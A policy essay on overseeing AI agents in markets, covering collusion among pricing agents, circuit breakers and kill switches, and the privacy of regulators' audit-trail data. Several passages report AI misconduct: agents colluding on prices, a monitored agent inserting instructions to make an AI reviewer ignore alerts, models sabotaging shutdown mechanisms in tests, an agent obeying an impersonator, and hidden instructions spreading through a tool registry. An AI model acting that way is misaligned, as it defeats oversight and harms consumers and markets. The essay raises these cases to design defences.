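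Honest mistakes are so common that they need different treatment. FINRA enforces the CAT's reporting rules for its members under an allocation plan. A fine of one cent for each of the 648 million stock records that arrived late on February 17 would have totaled about $6.5 million. A more sensible rule for agents would give firms a few days to correct errors and fine those whose error rates stay high.

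Deliberately false records deserve much heavier penalties, since they can give a firm an advantage as well as hide one. The SEC (2015) charged three Chicago traders with mislabeling options orders to get faster execution and lower fees. A retailer might similarly label its agent's decisions as human ones to avoid the testing duty. An authority could check the timing, because a person is unlikely to change 40 prices a day within two seconds of a rival.

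### Which anti-collusion methods carry over

Idowu and colleagues examined five groups of methods that authorities use against human cartels. They looked for equivalents for AI agents and listed the main problems with each.

**Changing the market** is probably the most promising approach, because it does not require proof that anyone colluded. Sealed bids make it harder for human bidders to maintain a cartel, since a member can secretly undercut the others. A marketplace could similarly make agents set prices without seeing rivals' latest ones, or show them only delayed averages. Without fining them, the European Commission got container shipping companies to stop announcing planned price increases. Using agents built on different models may also help. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Keppo and others in which more agents and more varied algorithms reduced collusion.

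These changes have drawbacks. If the marketplace hid prices from all agents, shoppers' agents would have trouble finding bargains, so the restriction should apply only to sellers' agents. Even then, a seller's agent might see prices on the public pages. Limits on messages could also block useful cooperation, such as arranging a delivery.

**Sanctions** on a company still apply when it changes or replaces its agent. Agents are easy to copy or modify, so a deployer could replace a banned "Model A" with a nearly identical "Model A.1". Authorities could also penalize agents directly. In a simulation by Chica and others, large penalties for charging more than the market average reduced collusion among learning agents almost to zero. But a real seller may charge more because its costs are higher, and the rule would do little if all sellers raised their prices together.

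**Leniency** gives a cartel member a reason to confess first. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. Leniency works less well when there is no secret to reveal, as when a pricing agent has no internal representation of collusion and its deployer doesn't know the agent is colluding. It could still make sense to offer a smaller reward to the first retailer that notices the pattern and hands over its logs.

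Banerjee, also cited in the paper, proposes protecting the first agent that cuts its price. If rivals punish it with their own price cuts, it receives a payment to make up the lost revenue. In theory, the promise alone breaks up the collusion, so nobody has to pay. But agents might learn to take turns colluding and claiming the payment.

Monitoring carries over well to AI agents because they can record much of what they do. It is hard to tell whether agents coordinated or were similar enough to make the same choice independently. Rerunning an agent's decisions with different rival prices would help, but the authority would also need to know what normal competition looks like in that market.

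Governance includes keeping the people who profit from an agent away from the controls that check it. For example, a retailer's pricing team should not set the threshold for a collusion alert. In public procurement, bidders sometimes certify that they have not consulted competitors. A retailer could similarly certify that its agent has no private channel to rivals' agents, because a false certification would be easier to prosecute than tacit collusion.

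Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents changing pseudonyms so that they can't form stable partnerships, but an investigator needs stable identifiers to link records. A marketplace could show competitors a new pseudonym for each agent every day and give the permanent identifiers only to the authority.

### How supervisors use AI for surveillance

Financial regulators are starting to use AI for some of this work. In July, PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reported that regulators, including Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), were building agents partly because they struggled to hire staff. In October, CFTC chairman Michael Selig said his agency was building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). On December 4, Davis's *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (2026) reported that agencies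 were using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications.

EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) describes a draft speech in which FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi said agents could help review cases and find gaps in intelligence, while human specialists would keep making the difficult judgments. Supervisors quoted in Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026) say it is a challenge to move quickly while keeping strong data and governance.

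An AI reviewer could make the 10,000 daily alerts manageable. Suppose it dismisses 99% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the real ones. Analysts would then have about 109 alerts a day, nine of them real, but the authority would miss about one real case a day without knowing it. People should therefore check a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

The reviewer could also share blind spots with the agents it monitors, especially if both run on provider X's model. Because it reads what those agents write, one of them could insert instructions to ignore an alert. An authority could test for both problems by planting known cases of collusion among the records, some containing such instructions, and counting how many the reviewer misses.

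## Who may halt interacting agents

Fines come too late to stop harm that spreads in minutes. Knight Capital's faulty software traded for about 45 minutes, and the SEC's penalty followed 14 months later. US stock markets have three faster defenses: a circuit breaker for the whole market, a price band for each stock and a kill switch inside each brokerage firm. Deployers and marketplaces can stop AI agents within their own systems, but nobody can stop them across all systems at once.

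### Three ways to halt stock trading

| | Market-wide circuit breaker | Price band on one stock | A firm's kill switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The S&P 500 index against the previous day's close | The stock's price against its average over the past five minutes | The firm's own orders, such as their number, size or total value |
| Who triggers it | A data system that the exchanges share, at falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | The stock's main exchange, if the price stays at the edge of the band | The firm's software or staff |
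| How long it lasts | 15 minutes at 7% or 13%, the rest of the day at 20% | Five minutes, which the exchange can extend | Until the firm lifts it |
| How trading restarts | An auction for each stock on its main exchange | The same | The firm fixes the fault and reconnects |

The exchanges and FINRA explain the market-wide circuit breaker in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The shared system receives a new index value every second and alerts the exchanges when the index has fallen 7%. Each stock's main exchange then orders a halt. Halts for 7% and 13% falls can each happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m. Other exchanges don't resume trading in a stock until its main exchange has reopened it.

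Price bands limit sudden jumps in a single stock. The SEC approved them in May 2012, after a trial of simpler single-stock circuit breakers that began in 2010, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. For most large stocks, the band extends 5% on either side of the recent average price. If a stock has averaged $100, exchanges can't execute a trade below $95 or above $105. Trading pauses only if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, so a single mistaken order usually doesn't halt trading.

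A kill switch blocks a firm's new orders and cancels those that haven't traded yet. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists the risk controls that brokers added under the market access rule as one of the improvements to US markets. Such controls work only if the firm connects them to its orders, and Knight had not connected its $2 million limit.

### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide breaker stopped trading four times as the COVID-19 pandemic spread:

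| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The breaker worked mechanically, halting trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, by the World Federation of Exchanges, reaches the same conclusion. In both cases, however, exchanges were assessing their own rules.

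*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. Prices became more volatile just after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen furthest. On balance, the study suggests that the halts helped, though it is hard to be sure because the Federal Reserve and Congress were also trying to steady the economy that month.

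The halts reached some markets later than others. CME, the exchange for S&P 500 futures, halted trading manually after hearing about each halt on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which roughly 4,400 contracts traded. Those trades stood, while options exchanges canceled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts. A trader who had bought options to offset a futures position could have been left with only the futures.

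### August 24, 2015: more than 1,000 halts in a morning

Price bands also caused trouble on August 24, 2015, when US stocks opened sharply lower. The SEC counted 1,278 halts, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. More than 1,000 of them, about 85%, were in exchange-traded funds, according to an estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

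These funds trade like stocks, and their prices normally follow the value of what they hold. But many of the stocks they held had not opened or had paused, so traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings and paused. When they reopened and began to recover, they hit the upper edge of the new band and paused again.

The exchanges later changed how they set the price bands when a stock opens without a trade. They also let a main exchange extend a pause and gradually accept a wider range of prices in the reopening auction. The March 2020 halts offered a test of the second change, because not every exchange had yet applied it to market-wide halts. Funds on exchanges that could extend the auction were less likely to pause again soon after reopening.

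Agents that depend on one another could fail if only some of them are halted. If a marketplace paused a supplier's agent but not the agents of the twelve retailers that buy from that supplier, the retailers' agents might treat the missing supply as a shortage and raise their prices.

### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in its main index of large stocks paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. The index crossed both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day, and again on January 7, when the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that night.

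Critics blame the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 6% and will close if it falls 7%. Anyone who may need cash that afternoon has a reason to sell now, but selling pushes the market closer to the limit and gives others the same reason to sell. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) cites economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's theoretical model of this effect. It also found that as Chinese stocks neared their daily price limits on crash days, buyers disappeared and sell orders soared. Ordinary panic could produce much the same pattern, though.

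Studies disagree about whether price limits calm trading. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed as stocks neared their limits, especially when prices were falling. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews earlier work and finds no consensus. Studies of stocks in Taiwan and Korea found a magnet effect, in which prices move faster toward a limit as they near it, though in Taiwan the evidence was weak for falling prices. A study of US Treasury bond futures found that prices tended to reverse instead.

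The MWCB Working Group sees no magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as a halt approaches, at the US thresholds of 7% and 13%. On March 11, 2020, the index fell 6.07% and then rebounded, and on March 16 it came within a percentage point of 13% without reaching it. This is a weak test because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for such a rush. The group draws no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which the market has never reached under the current rules.

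I would put more weight on the distance between thresholds. The US breaker first tripped on October 27, 1997, after a fall of about 4.5%. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 24 minutes prices fell to the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. Those thresholds were only about three percentage points apart, and China's were two. The current US thresholds are at least six points apart.

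The effect could be stronger for agents, because software can calculate exactly how close a threshold is, and agents on the same model might all decide to act just before it. It could also be weaker, because a deployer could tell its agent not to rush, and the agent might comply more reliably than a frightened investor.

### What to measure and where to stop agents

Agents have no equivalent of the S&P 500, so each market would need its own measure. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests watching for a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking over a resource, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. Reid and colleagues add the rate at which shopping agents switch sellers across several marketplaces. Breeden has said that financial supervisors are considering similar guardrails for trading agents.

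High activity alone shouldn't trip a circuit breaker, since a holiday sale would also produce it. A marketplace could, for example, halt agents only when their orders arrive faster than in the busiest hour of the past year and have doubled twice within a minute. If the activity spanned several marketplaces, the breaker would need their combined totals.

Each place to halt an agent leaves something running:

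| Where to halt | Who controls it | What they could measure | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Provider | Requests from one account or many | Actions already under way, and agents that switch to another model |
| Credentials, the keys that let an agent use other services | Deployer, or the service that accepts them | Actions per minute, spending per hour | The agent's work on other services |
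| Payments | Bank or payment network | Number and value of agents' payments | Messages, price changes and file edits |
| Platform | Platform operator | Orders, price changes, mass switching | The same agents on other platforms |
| Servers | Deployer or cloud company | Computing use | Copies on other servers |

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) also lists the processors and the power supply. Both are imprecise places to intervene, because cutting the power might interrupt service to unrelated customers and corrupt the logs an investigator needs. Halting agents at any of these places does not reverse a payment or recall a message.

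The halt also shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Perez cites tests in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, though the situations were contrived and resistance was much rarer in realistic ones. An agent may also obey the wrong person. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down and handed over its administrator privileges to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. Whoever receives a stop order should therefore verify the sender and carry out the order through something the agent can't change, such as its credentials.

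An operator can often slow agents down instead of stopping them. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes starting with higher transaction fees or limits on the fastest agents, and pausing all non-essential activity only as a last resort. Deployers could also cap their own agents' actions and spending, much as brokers do with orders. In a simulated stock market, *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that price limits and full halts usually prevented falls about equally well. If the same is true of agents, a limit is the better first step because legitimate business can continue.

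### Why nobody can stop a cascade across platforms

Suppose an attacker adds hidden instructions to a popular tool in a public registry, and agents at 40 firms pick them up. The registry can remove the tool, but the instructions are already in those agents' messages and files. A marketplace can block the agents it recognizes, and a provider can suspend accounts that use its model. Each company stops part of the spread, but the agents it hasn't reached can pass the instructions back to the others.

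Reid and colleagues find that the components of a wider halt are well understood. Markets have circuit breakers, software registries can withdraw a bad release, and cybersecurity teams coordinate responses to attacks. But nobody has connected these across platforms. The operators have "neither the convening forum nor the legal cover" to act together, and no standards body has brought them together to build a joint system.

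Voluntary cooperation has partly worked before. Perez describes how the organization that coordinates internet domain names brought together antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers to respond to Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do."

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that shutting down an AI system is fairly straightforward in a data center but would be much harder once the system has spread to personal computers. In that case, it may be easier to protect the systems the agents act on, by building circuit breakers into stock markets, power grids and supply chains.

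Legal protection matters because a halt costs someone money. A deployer might sue a marketplace for lost sales, and if several marketplaces agreed to shut out the same deployer, they might also face an antitrust claim. Reid and colleagues say it is unclear what protection an operator would have. Stock exchanges are better protected. The SEC approves their halt rules, and US courts have generally held them immune from damages claims over regulatory decisions such as suspending trading.

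AI laws fill little of this gap. Of 40 AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined, only seven contain binding requirements to stop anything:

- **European Union:** High-risk systems must have a stop button or similar procedure, but no public authority can press it. Authorities can order a system or model off the market.
- **South Korea:** The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. A purely financial cascade wouldn't qualify.
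- **Vietnam:** Government agencies can require a temporary suspension after a serious incident.

None of the seven explains how to halt a system at several places at once. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 but not passed, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to stop a model, cut off access or suspend a pattern of use.

Perez also analyzed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. In most of the cases where a stop had been possible, nobody had the legal authority to order it. For systems that act on their own, however, the technical means were usually missing. Two language models classified the incidents, and the share attributed to missing legal authority depends heavily on how they counted deepfakes. Still, the result suggests that a law granting the power to halt agents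 would also have to require working off switches.

### How much a few minutes matter

In 2011, two booksellers' programs on Amazon each set a price for the same biology book based on the other's price. One charged about 27% more than its rival, and the rival charged slightly less than the first. They repriced about once a day, so the price doubled roughly every three days, and it passed $23 million before anyone intervened. Agents that repriced every seven seconds would double the price about every 20 seconds.

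The growth before a halt depends on the delay and the doubling time:

growth factor = 2<sup>delay ÷ doubling time</sup>

If interacting agents double a price every 20 seconds, a person who takes five minutes to decide to halt them allows 15 doublings, and a $40 kettle would cost about $1.3 million. An automatic halt after 40 seconds allows only two doublings, so the kettle would cost $160.

The same arithmetic applies to agents that place orders with one another. Suppose they begin at one order a second:

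| Time until the halt | Doublings | Growth factor | Orders placed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 2 | 4 | About 87 |
| 1 minute | 3 | 8 | About 200 |
| 2 minutes | 6 | 64 | About 1,800 |
| 5 minutes | 15 | 32,768 | About 945,000 |

CME's staff took about a minute in March 2020, but they were already on the call when each halt began. Someone who first has to work out what is happening may need more than five minutes.

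Real loops usually run out of a resource such as money, stock or computing capacity, so the five-minute figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Many harms are also much slower. When the retailers' prices rise by 0.8% a day, waiting five minutes, or even a day, for a person to look at the evidence does no harm. Automatic halts make sense only where the harm can multiply before a person could reasonably respond.

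### The harm of a wrong halt

Suppose 1,000 marketplaces and payment services each check for runaway activity once a minute, and any one check has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false halt. Together they would make 1.44 million checks a day and cause about ten false halts a week.

Some halts would do little damage, but others would interrupt transactions halfway. An agent booking travel might have paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel. A retailer might have taken a customer's money for a kettle without reserving one. If a pharmacy's agent orders through the same marketplace, a halt meant for kettle sellers could delay medicine.

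A halt can also affect many more people than it targets. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models applied only to foreign nationals, but the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so everyone lost access. Perez notes that Anthropic disputed the evidence behind the order and argued that no one had shown any harm.

It is better to halt agents in stages than all at once. Operators shut down a chemical plant in a set order because stopping it abruptly can cause the leak they want to prevent. A marketplace could first block new orders, then give agents a few minutes to complete or cancel those in progress, and only then cut off access. Hospitals and other essential users could keep ordering through a separate channel with tighter limits.

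Reid and colleagues suggest a waiting period before transactions become final. If payments between agents cleared after ten minutes, an operator who halted the agents could cancel suspicious payments without having to recover the money. Buyers who need something immediately would dislike this, so the delay should probably apply only to large or unusual payments.

Restarting also has to follow a set order. Since October 2020, S&P 500 futures have resumed trading five minutes before stocks, which gives traders a guide to prices. A marketplace could similarly readmit a few agents at a time and check whether the loop returns.

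### Automatic rules or human judgment

After the crash of October 1987, a presidential task force concluded that it was "far better to design and implement coherent, coordinated circuit breaker mechanisms in advance." The same argument applies to agents. Rules set beforehand take effect quickly, apply equally to a marketplace's own agents and everyone else's, and let firms know what to prepare for. Firms can also rehearse them, as exchanges do several times a year.

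People don't always use a stop switch, even when it is within reach. Perez describes an accident near Boston in February 2026 in which riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button. The man later died. A manager deciding whether to halt a profitable marketplace on uncertain evidence has more reason to hesitate than those riders did.

The strongest objection is that nobody knows where to set the thresholds. The first US stock market circuit breaker, in 1988, was set to halt trading after a fall of about 12%. By 1997 the trigger was down to about 5%, and exchanges raised it to 10% after the halts that October. The market then fell about 9% in the May 2010 crash without triggering a halt, so they lowered the threshold to 7%. The exchanges had a single well-known index and decades of prices, while a marketplace for agents may have neither.

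A competitor could also trip a breaker on purpose by flooding a marketplace with orders on its rivals' busiest day. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the trigger conditions so that agents can't exploit them. But firms can't prepare for a secret rule, and the public can't tell whether an operator applied it fairly. As a compromise, the operator could publish what the breaker measures, how long a halt lasts and how agents restart, but give the exact threshold only to the authority that approves the rule. The operator could disclose the threshold after each halt and then change it.

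The best arrangement is probably a short automatic pause that a person must approve to extend:

1. The platform or payment operator pauses the affected activity automatically for up to two minutes.
2. A trained employee can extend the pause to 30 minutes, with a written reason.
3. Only a public authority can extend it further or order other platforms to join.

The law could protect operators from damages claims when they follow an approved rule in good faith, but not when they use a halt to harm a competitor. Deployers would keep the power to stop their own agents at any time.

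Public review should follow every halt. In September 2020 the SEC asked the exchanges to study that March's halts, and they reported a year after the halts occurred. A marketplace that might face its next cascade within days should publish at least a preliminary account within a week, including the transactions the halt interrupted. Reviewers also need to look at near misses like the one in May 2010, because a breaker whose threshold is too high won't trip, and there will be no halt to investigate.

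## Who may see the data and what must stay private

To investigate or halt AI agents, an authority has to read records that firms and their customers would rather keep private. US securities regulators have already fought over such records. The exchanges and FINRA finished a database of investors' names and addresses for the consolidated audit trail (CAT) in July 2024, and the SEC began dismantling it less than seven months later.

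### How the CAT lost its customers' names

The 2016 plan for the CAT required brokers to report who was behind each order. The SEC then cut this information in stages:

| Date | What brokers had to report about a customer |
|---|---|
| 2016 plan | Name, address, date of birth, tax number and account number |
| March 2020 | Name, address and year of birth |
| February 2025 | None of these for people with a US tax number, but still names and addresses for foreigners and companies |
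| January 2026 | None of these for anyone |

The January 2026 amendment also requires the CAT's operator to delete the customer details it already holds. The exchanges and FINRA expect to save $7 million to $9 million a year, after a one-time cost of about $5 million. The SEC's main reason for the amendment was security. Hackers had become more sophisticated, and regulators could get names from brokers when they needed them.

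Each order still carries a customer code. The broker scrambles the customer's tax number and sends the result to an isolated database, which scrambles it again to produce the code. The broker never sees the final code. The database has to keep the first scrambled value, or it would give the same person a new code every time.

The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, told the SEC that a thief who stole the scrambled Social Security numbers could recover the originals by scrambling all billion possible numbers and looking for matches. The exchanges replied that the database is separate from everything else and that very few staff can enter it. Those safeguards make theft less likely but don't make the scrambling harder to reverse.

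SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, reported its members' concern that once a regulator learns whose code it has, it can follow that person's trades at every broker, with no evidence of wrongdoing and no time limit. A group of exchanges answered that the codes contain no personal information and pose no privacy risk. This seems too strong, since the purpose of the code is to follow one customer everywhere.

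The advocacy group Better Markets opposed the cuts, saying they would make it harder to identify manipulators, while hackers could still steal the same details from banks and brokers.

Civil-liberties lawyers want to go much further. In *Davidson v. Atkins*, a 2024 lawsuit, two investors and a think tank argue that the CAT violates the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments. Their lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance call the CAT the largest government-mandated collection of personal financial data in American history in a press release, *NCLA to Federal Court* (2026). They also say regulators can access the data "forever", though the SEC has allowed the exchanges and FINRA to delete anything older than three years.

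No court has ruled on these claims. According to Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al*, the SEC asked for a pause in June 2025 because changes to the CAT might make the case moot. By July 2026 the case had been on hold for a year, and the SEC wanted six more months.

Some members of Congress share the concern. In a February letter (House Financial Services Committee, 2026), committee chairman French Hill and two colleagues praised the cuts and asked the SEC to consider writing them into a rule. A rule would be harder for a later SEC to reverse than an exemption.

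### How regulators now identify a customer

A regulator who starts from a suspicious order now has to take several steps:

1. Find every other order with the same customer code.
2. Look up the account identifiers that each broker uses for that customer.
3. Ask each broker for the customer's name and address.
4. Match the replies to the orders.

The reverse search is still quick, because a regulator who already has someone's tax number can enter it and get the code.

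Regulators mostly make these requests through the older "blue sheets" system. The SEC says firms have 10 business days to respond. Blue sheets don't include the CAT's account identifiers or customer codes, so the two sets of records are awkward to join. Blue sheets also contain tax numbers in plain text. If regulators now send more of these requests, as the Financial Information Forum expects, the SEC will have shifted some of the privacy risk from the CAT to blue sheets.

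SIFMA and the forum both want an automated system in which a regulator submits an account identifier and the broker returns only that customer's details. The SEC agrees that this could eventually help replace blue sheets, and in March 2026 FINRA was considering how to build it.

After brokers objected, the exchanges shelved a larger savings package that would also have abolished the customer codes. A December notice in the Federal Register (2025) estimates that abolishing them would have saved $6.5 million to $9 million a year in cloud fees, plus some of the operator's charges.

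Companies are also hard to identify. Of the roughly 4.2 million US companies and other organizations recorded as customers in the CAT, fewer than 1% had a legal entity identifier, the international code for companies. A register of AI agents would therefore have to require each deployer to get one.

### Why agent records reveal more than orders

A stock order shows that someone wants 100 shares at $20, but not why. An agent's log often includes the reason, because people give agents instructions in ordinary sentences. Someone might tell a shopping agent to find a kettle under $50 that is light enough for a person with arthritis, and to send it to a new address that an ex-husband must not learn. Replacing the shopper's name with a code would do little to protect their privacy if the text remained.

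Business instructions also reveal a firm's plans. Retailer A might tell its agent to sell 400 kettles before a new model arrives in May, and never to go below $31. A rival who read this could wait for A to cut its price. The log might also contain a confidential offer that a supplier never agreed to share.

Records of which agents contacted each other can reveal confidential information even without the text of the messages. If a retailer's agent exchanges forty messages in a day with the agent of a law firm that handles bankruptcies, a supplier who saw the record might suspect that the retailer is in financial trouble. An authority should therefore treat these records as sensitive, even though they reveal much less than the messages themselves.

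### Legal limits on collecting agent records

**Data protection.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, so it would cover the shopper's instructions but generally not Retailer A's sales plan. A statute could give an authority a legal basis to collect personal data, but the authority would still have to state its purpose, collect no more than it needs and delete the data afterwards. Health details need a stronger justification. Replacing names with codes doesn't avoid these rules if the authority can look the names up.

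A court could strike down a requirement to collect everyone's records. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep data on who contacted whom, partly because it covered people with no connection to crime. A database of every shopper's agent activity would face a similar objection. The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data abroad.

Trade-secret law generally protects valuable information that a firm takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A legislature can still require firms to give such information to a regulator, but the law limits what the regulator can do with it. US federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government might owe a company compensation for disclosing secrets it had promised to protect. A monitoring law should say that firms keep their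 trade-secret rights in what they report, and that competitors can't get the records through a freedom-of-information request.

**US limits on government collection.** The Fourth Amendment restricts unreasonable searches. Under the third-party doctrine, people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to others. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) traces the doctrine to a 1979 ruling. Because investors give their orders to brokers, the doctrine has helped the government defend collections like the CAT.

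The Supreme Court has been narrowing the doctrine. It held in 2018 that police conduct a search when they get days or months of a phone's location records from a phone company. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that *Chatrie v. United States* raised the same question about a few hours of data from a technology company. On June 29, 2026, the court ruled 6–3 that getting this data was also a search, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The court didn't decide whether the warrant was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*.

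The New Civil Liberties Alliance argues that the CAT is an even greater intrusion than the one in *Chatrie*. A court might disagree, since *Chatrie* was about police and phone locations, and brokers have long had to keep records for their regulators. But instructions to an agent resemble private correspondence more than stock orders do. A law that collects retailers' price changes is therefore much easier to defend in court than one that collects shoppers' conversations with their agents.

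In 2015, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law because it gave hotels no chance to object before police inspected their guest registers. Firms that receive a demand for agent records should probably have a quick way to challenge it before they face a penalty.

### Three ways to share records

**A central database** works like the CAT:

1. Every firm sends its records each day, with codes in place of names.
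2. The operator links them into one history.
3. Analysts search the whole history whenever they have an approved reason.
4. They ask the firm for a name or the text of a message only if they need it.

Analysts can search the database for patterns that nobody had thought of when the records arrived, but it also holds records of firms and people who aren't suspected of anything.

**Firm-held records** stay where they are until an authority asks for them:

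1. Each firm keeps its own log in a common format.
2. It sends the authority a daily hash of the log, which would expose any later change.
3. The authority sends a query, such as every price change for one kettle in the first week of March.
4. Each firm's software returns only the matching records.
5. The authority joins the replies.

The request system that brokers want would work this way for customers' names. Its main weakness is that a query warns the firm that it may be under suspicion. The authority can send the same query to all twelve retailers so that none of them knows which one it suspects.

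**Shared totals** let an authority learn a sum without seeing the numbers behind it. The technique is called secure aggregation. Suppose three retailers want to report their average wholesale cost without revealing their own. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its cost and the other subtracts:

| Retailer | True cost | Random numbers | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
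| A | 25 | +40, +17 | 82 |
| B | 26 | −40, +30 | 16 |
| C | 27 | −17, −30 | −20 |
| Total | 78 | 0 | 78 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the authority learns that the average cost is $26. It can't work out A's cost from the 82. Real systems use very large random numbers and can handle a firm dropping out halfway.

Each design needs different access rules:

| | Central database | Firm-held records | Shared totals |
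|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The law lists the harms analysts may look for and bans commercial or political use | Each query names a suspected harm, a market and dates | The law lists which totals the authority may compute |
| Approval | A supervisor for ordinary searches, and an independent official for names or message text | An official outside the investigating team, with a chance for firms to object | Public approval of each new kind of total |
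| Logging | Every search, with the analyst's name and reason | Every query and reply, at both the authority and the firm | Every total released |
| Retention | Until the deadline for bringing a case, but less for message text | The same at the firm, while the authority deletes replies when a case closes | Totals indefinitely, but individual reports only until the sum is complete |
| After a breach | The authority tells everyone affected | Whoever lost the records tells the authority and everyone affected | The operator stops releasing totals until it knows whether anyone can recover the original figures |

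A duty to report data breaches needs a deadline. The GDPR, as the EU adopted it in 2016, generally gives an organization 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to its regulator. A monitoring law could apply the same deadline to breaches of business secrets, which the GDPR doesn't protect.

Logging the totals the authority receives matters because two totals that are harmless separately can together reveal one firm's private figure. If the authority gets the total for twelve retailers and then the total for eleven of them, it can subtract to find the twelfth retailer's figure.

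The CAT already has many of the safeguards that a central database needs. Its rules restrict use to regulatory purposes and require multi-factor authentication, and the system records every query. Even so, the SEC has asked what would stop an official from monitoring someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus", and whether AI could detect misuse in the logs. The logs deter such misuse only if someone outside the official's team reads them.

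### How to measure correlation from a total

An authority can tell from totals alone how closely agents move together. Suppose *n* agents trade every day, and each agent's net buying or selling has variance *v*, a measure of how much it changes from day to day. If the average correlation between two agents is *r*, then:

variance of the total = *n* · *v* · (1 + (*n* − 1) · *r*)

The total varies because each agent's trading varies, which contributes *n* · *v*. It varies more if the agents tend to buy and sell together. There are *n* · (*n* − 1) ordered pairs of agents, and each contributes *r* · *v* on average. With 100 agents:

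| Average correlation | Variance of the total | The agents vary like this many independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100*v* | 100 |
| 0.01 | 199*v* | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1,090*v* | 9 |
| 1 | 10,000*v* | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice between two agents, makes the variance of the total almost eleven times as large. The authority can also calculate the correlation from the variance. If it observes a variance of 1,090*v*, it divides by 100*v* to get 10.9, subtracts 1 and divides by 99, which gives 0.1.

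### A test on AI-managed portfolios

In October, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) applied this method to a simulated stock market. AI agents managed clients' portfolios of 20 large US stocks, whose price movements were based on real returns from 1990 to 2022. Each agent formed a view of the market, chose a portfolio, checked its risk and traded.

In the proposed system, each investment platform scales its clients' trades to have the same variance, limits extreme values and adds them up. The platforms combine their sums by secure aggregation and add random noise, so that the published total reveals very little about any one client. This guarantee is called differential privacy, and a smaller value of its parameter ε means stronger protection. The supervisor squares each day's total, averages the squares and subtracts the variance that the noise added.

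The noise reduced accuracy very little. Kohli used the totals to estimate how many independent investors the agents resembled. At the strictest setting tested, the median error was 0.2% with 100,000 clients and 0.002% with 10 million. These figures cover only the error from the noise. In a separate test with 750 days of data and no noise, chance variation produced an error of about 5%.

Kohli also tested a circuit breaker that never sees an individual client's trades. When the agents' combined trading reaches 20% of the market's daily volume, it caps their trading at 10%. Using the exact total, it made the worst five-day falls that the agents caused 41% smaller. With noisy totals, the result depended on the number of clients:

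| Clients | ε | Reduction in the worst falls | Change in days on which the breaker tripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 24% | 23.4 percentage points more |
| 100,000 | 4 | 39% | 2.6 points more |
| 1 million | 0.5 | 42% | 1.0 point fewer |
| 10 million | 0.5 | 41% | None |

The private circuit breaker therefore works about as well as the exact one in a large market, but in a small market the noise trips it so often that it interferes with ordinary trading.

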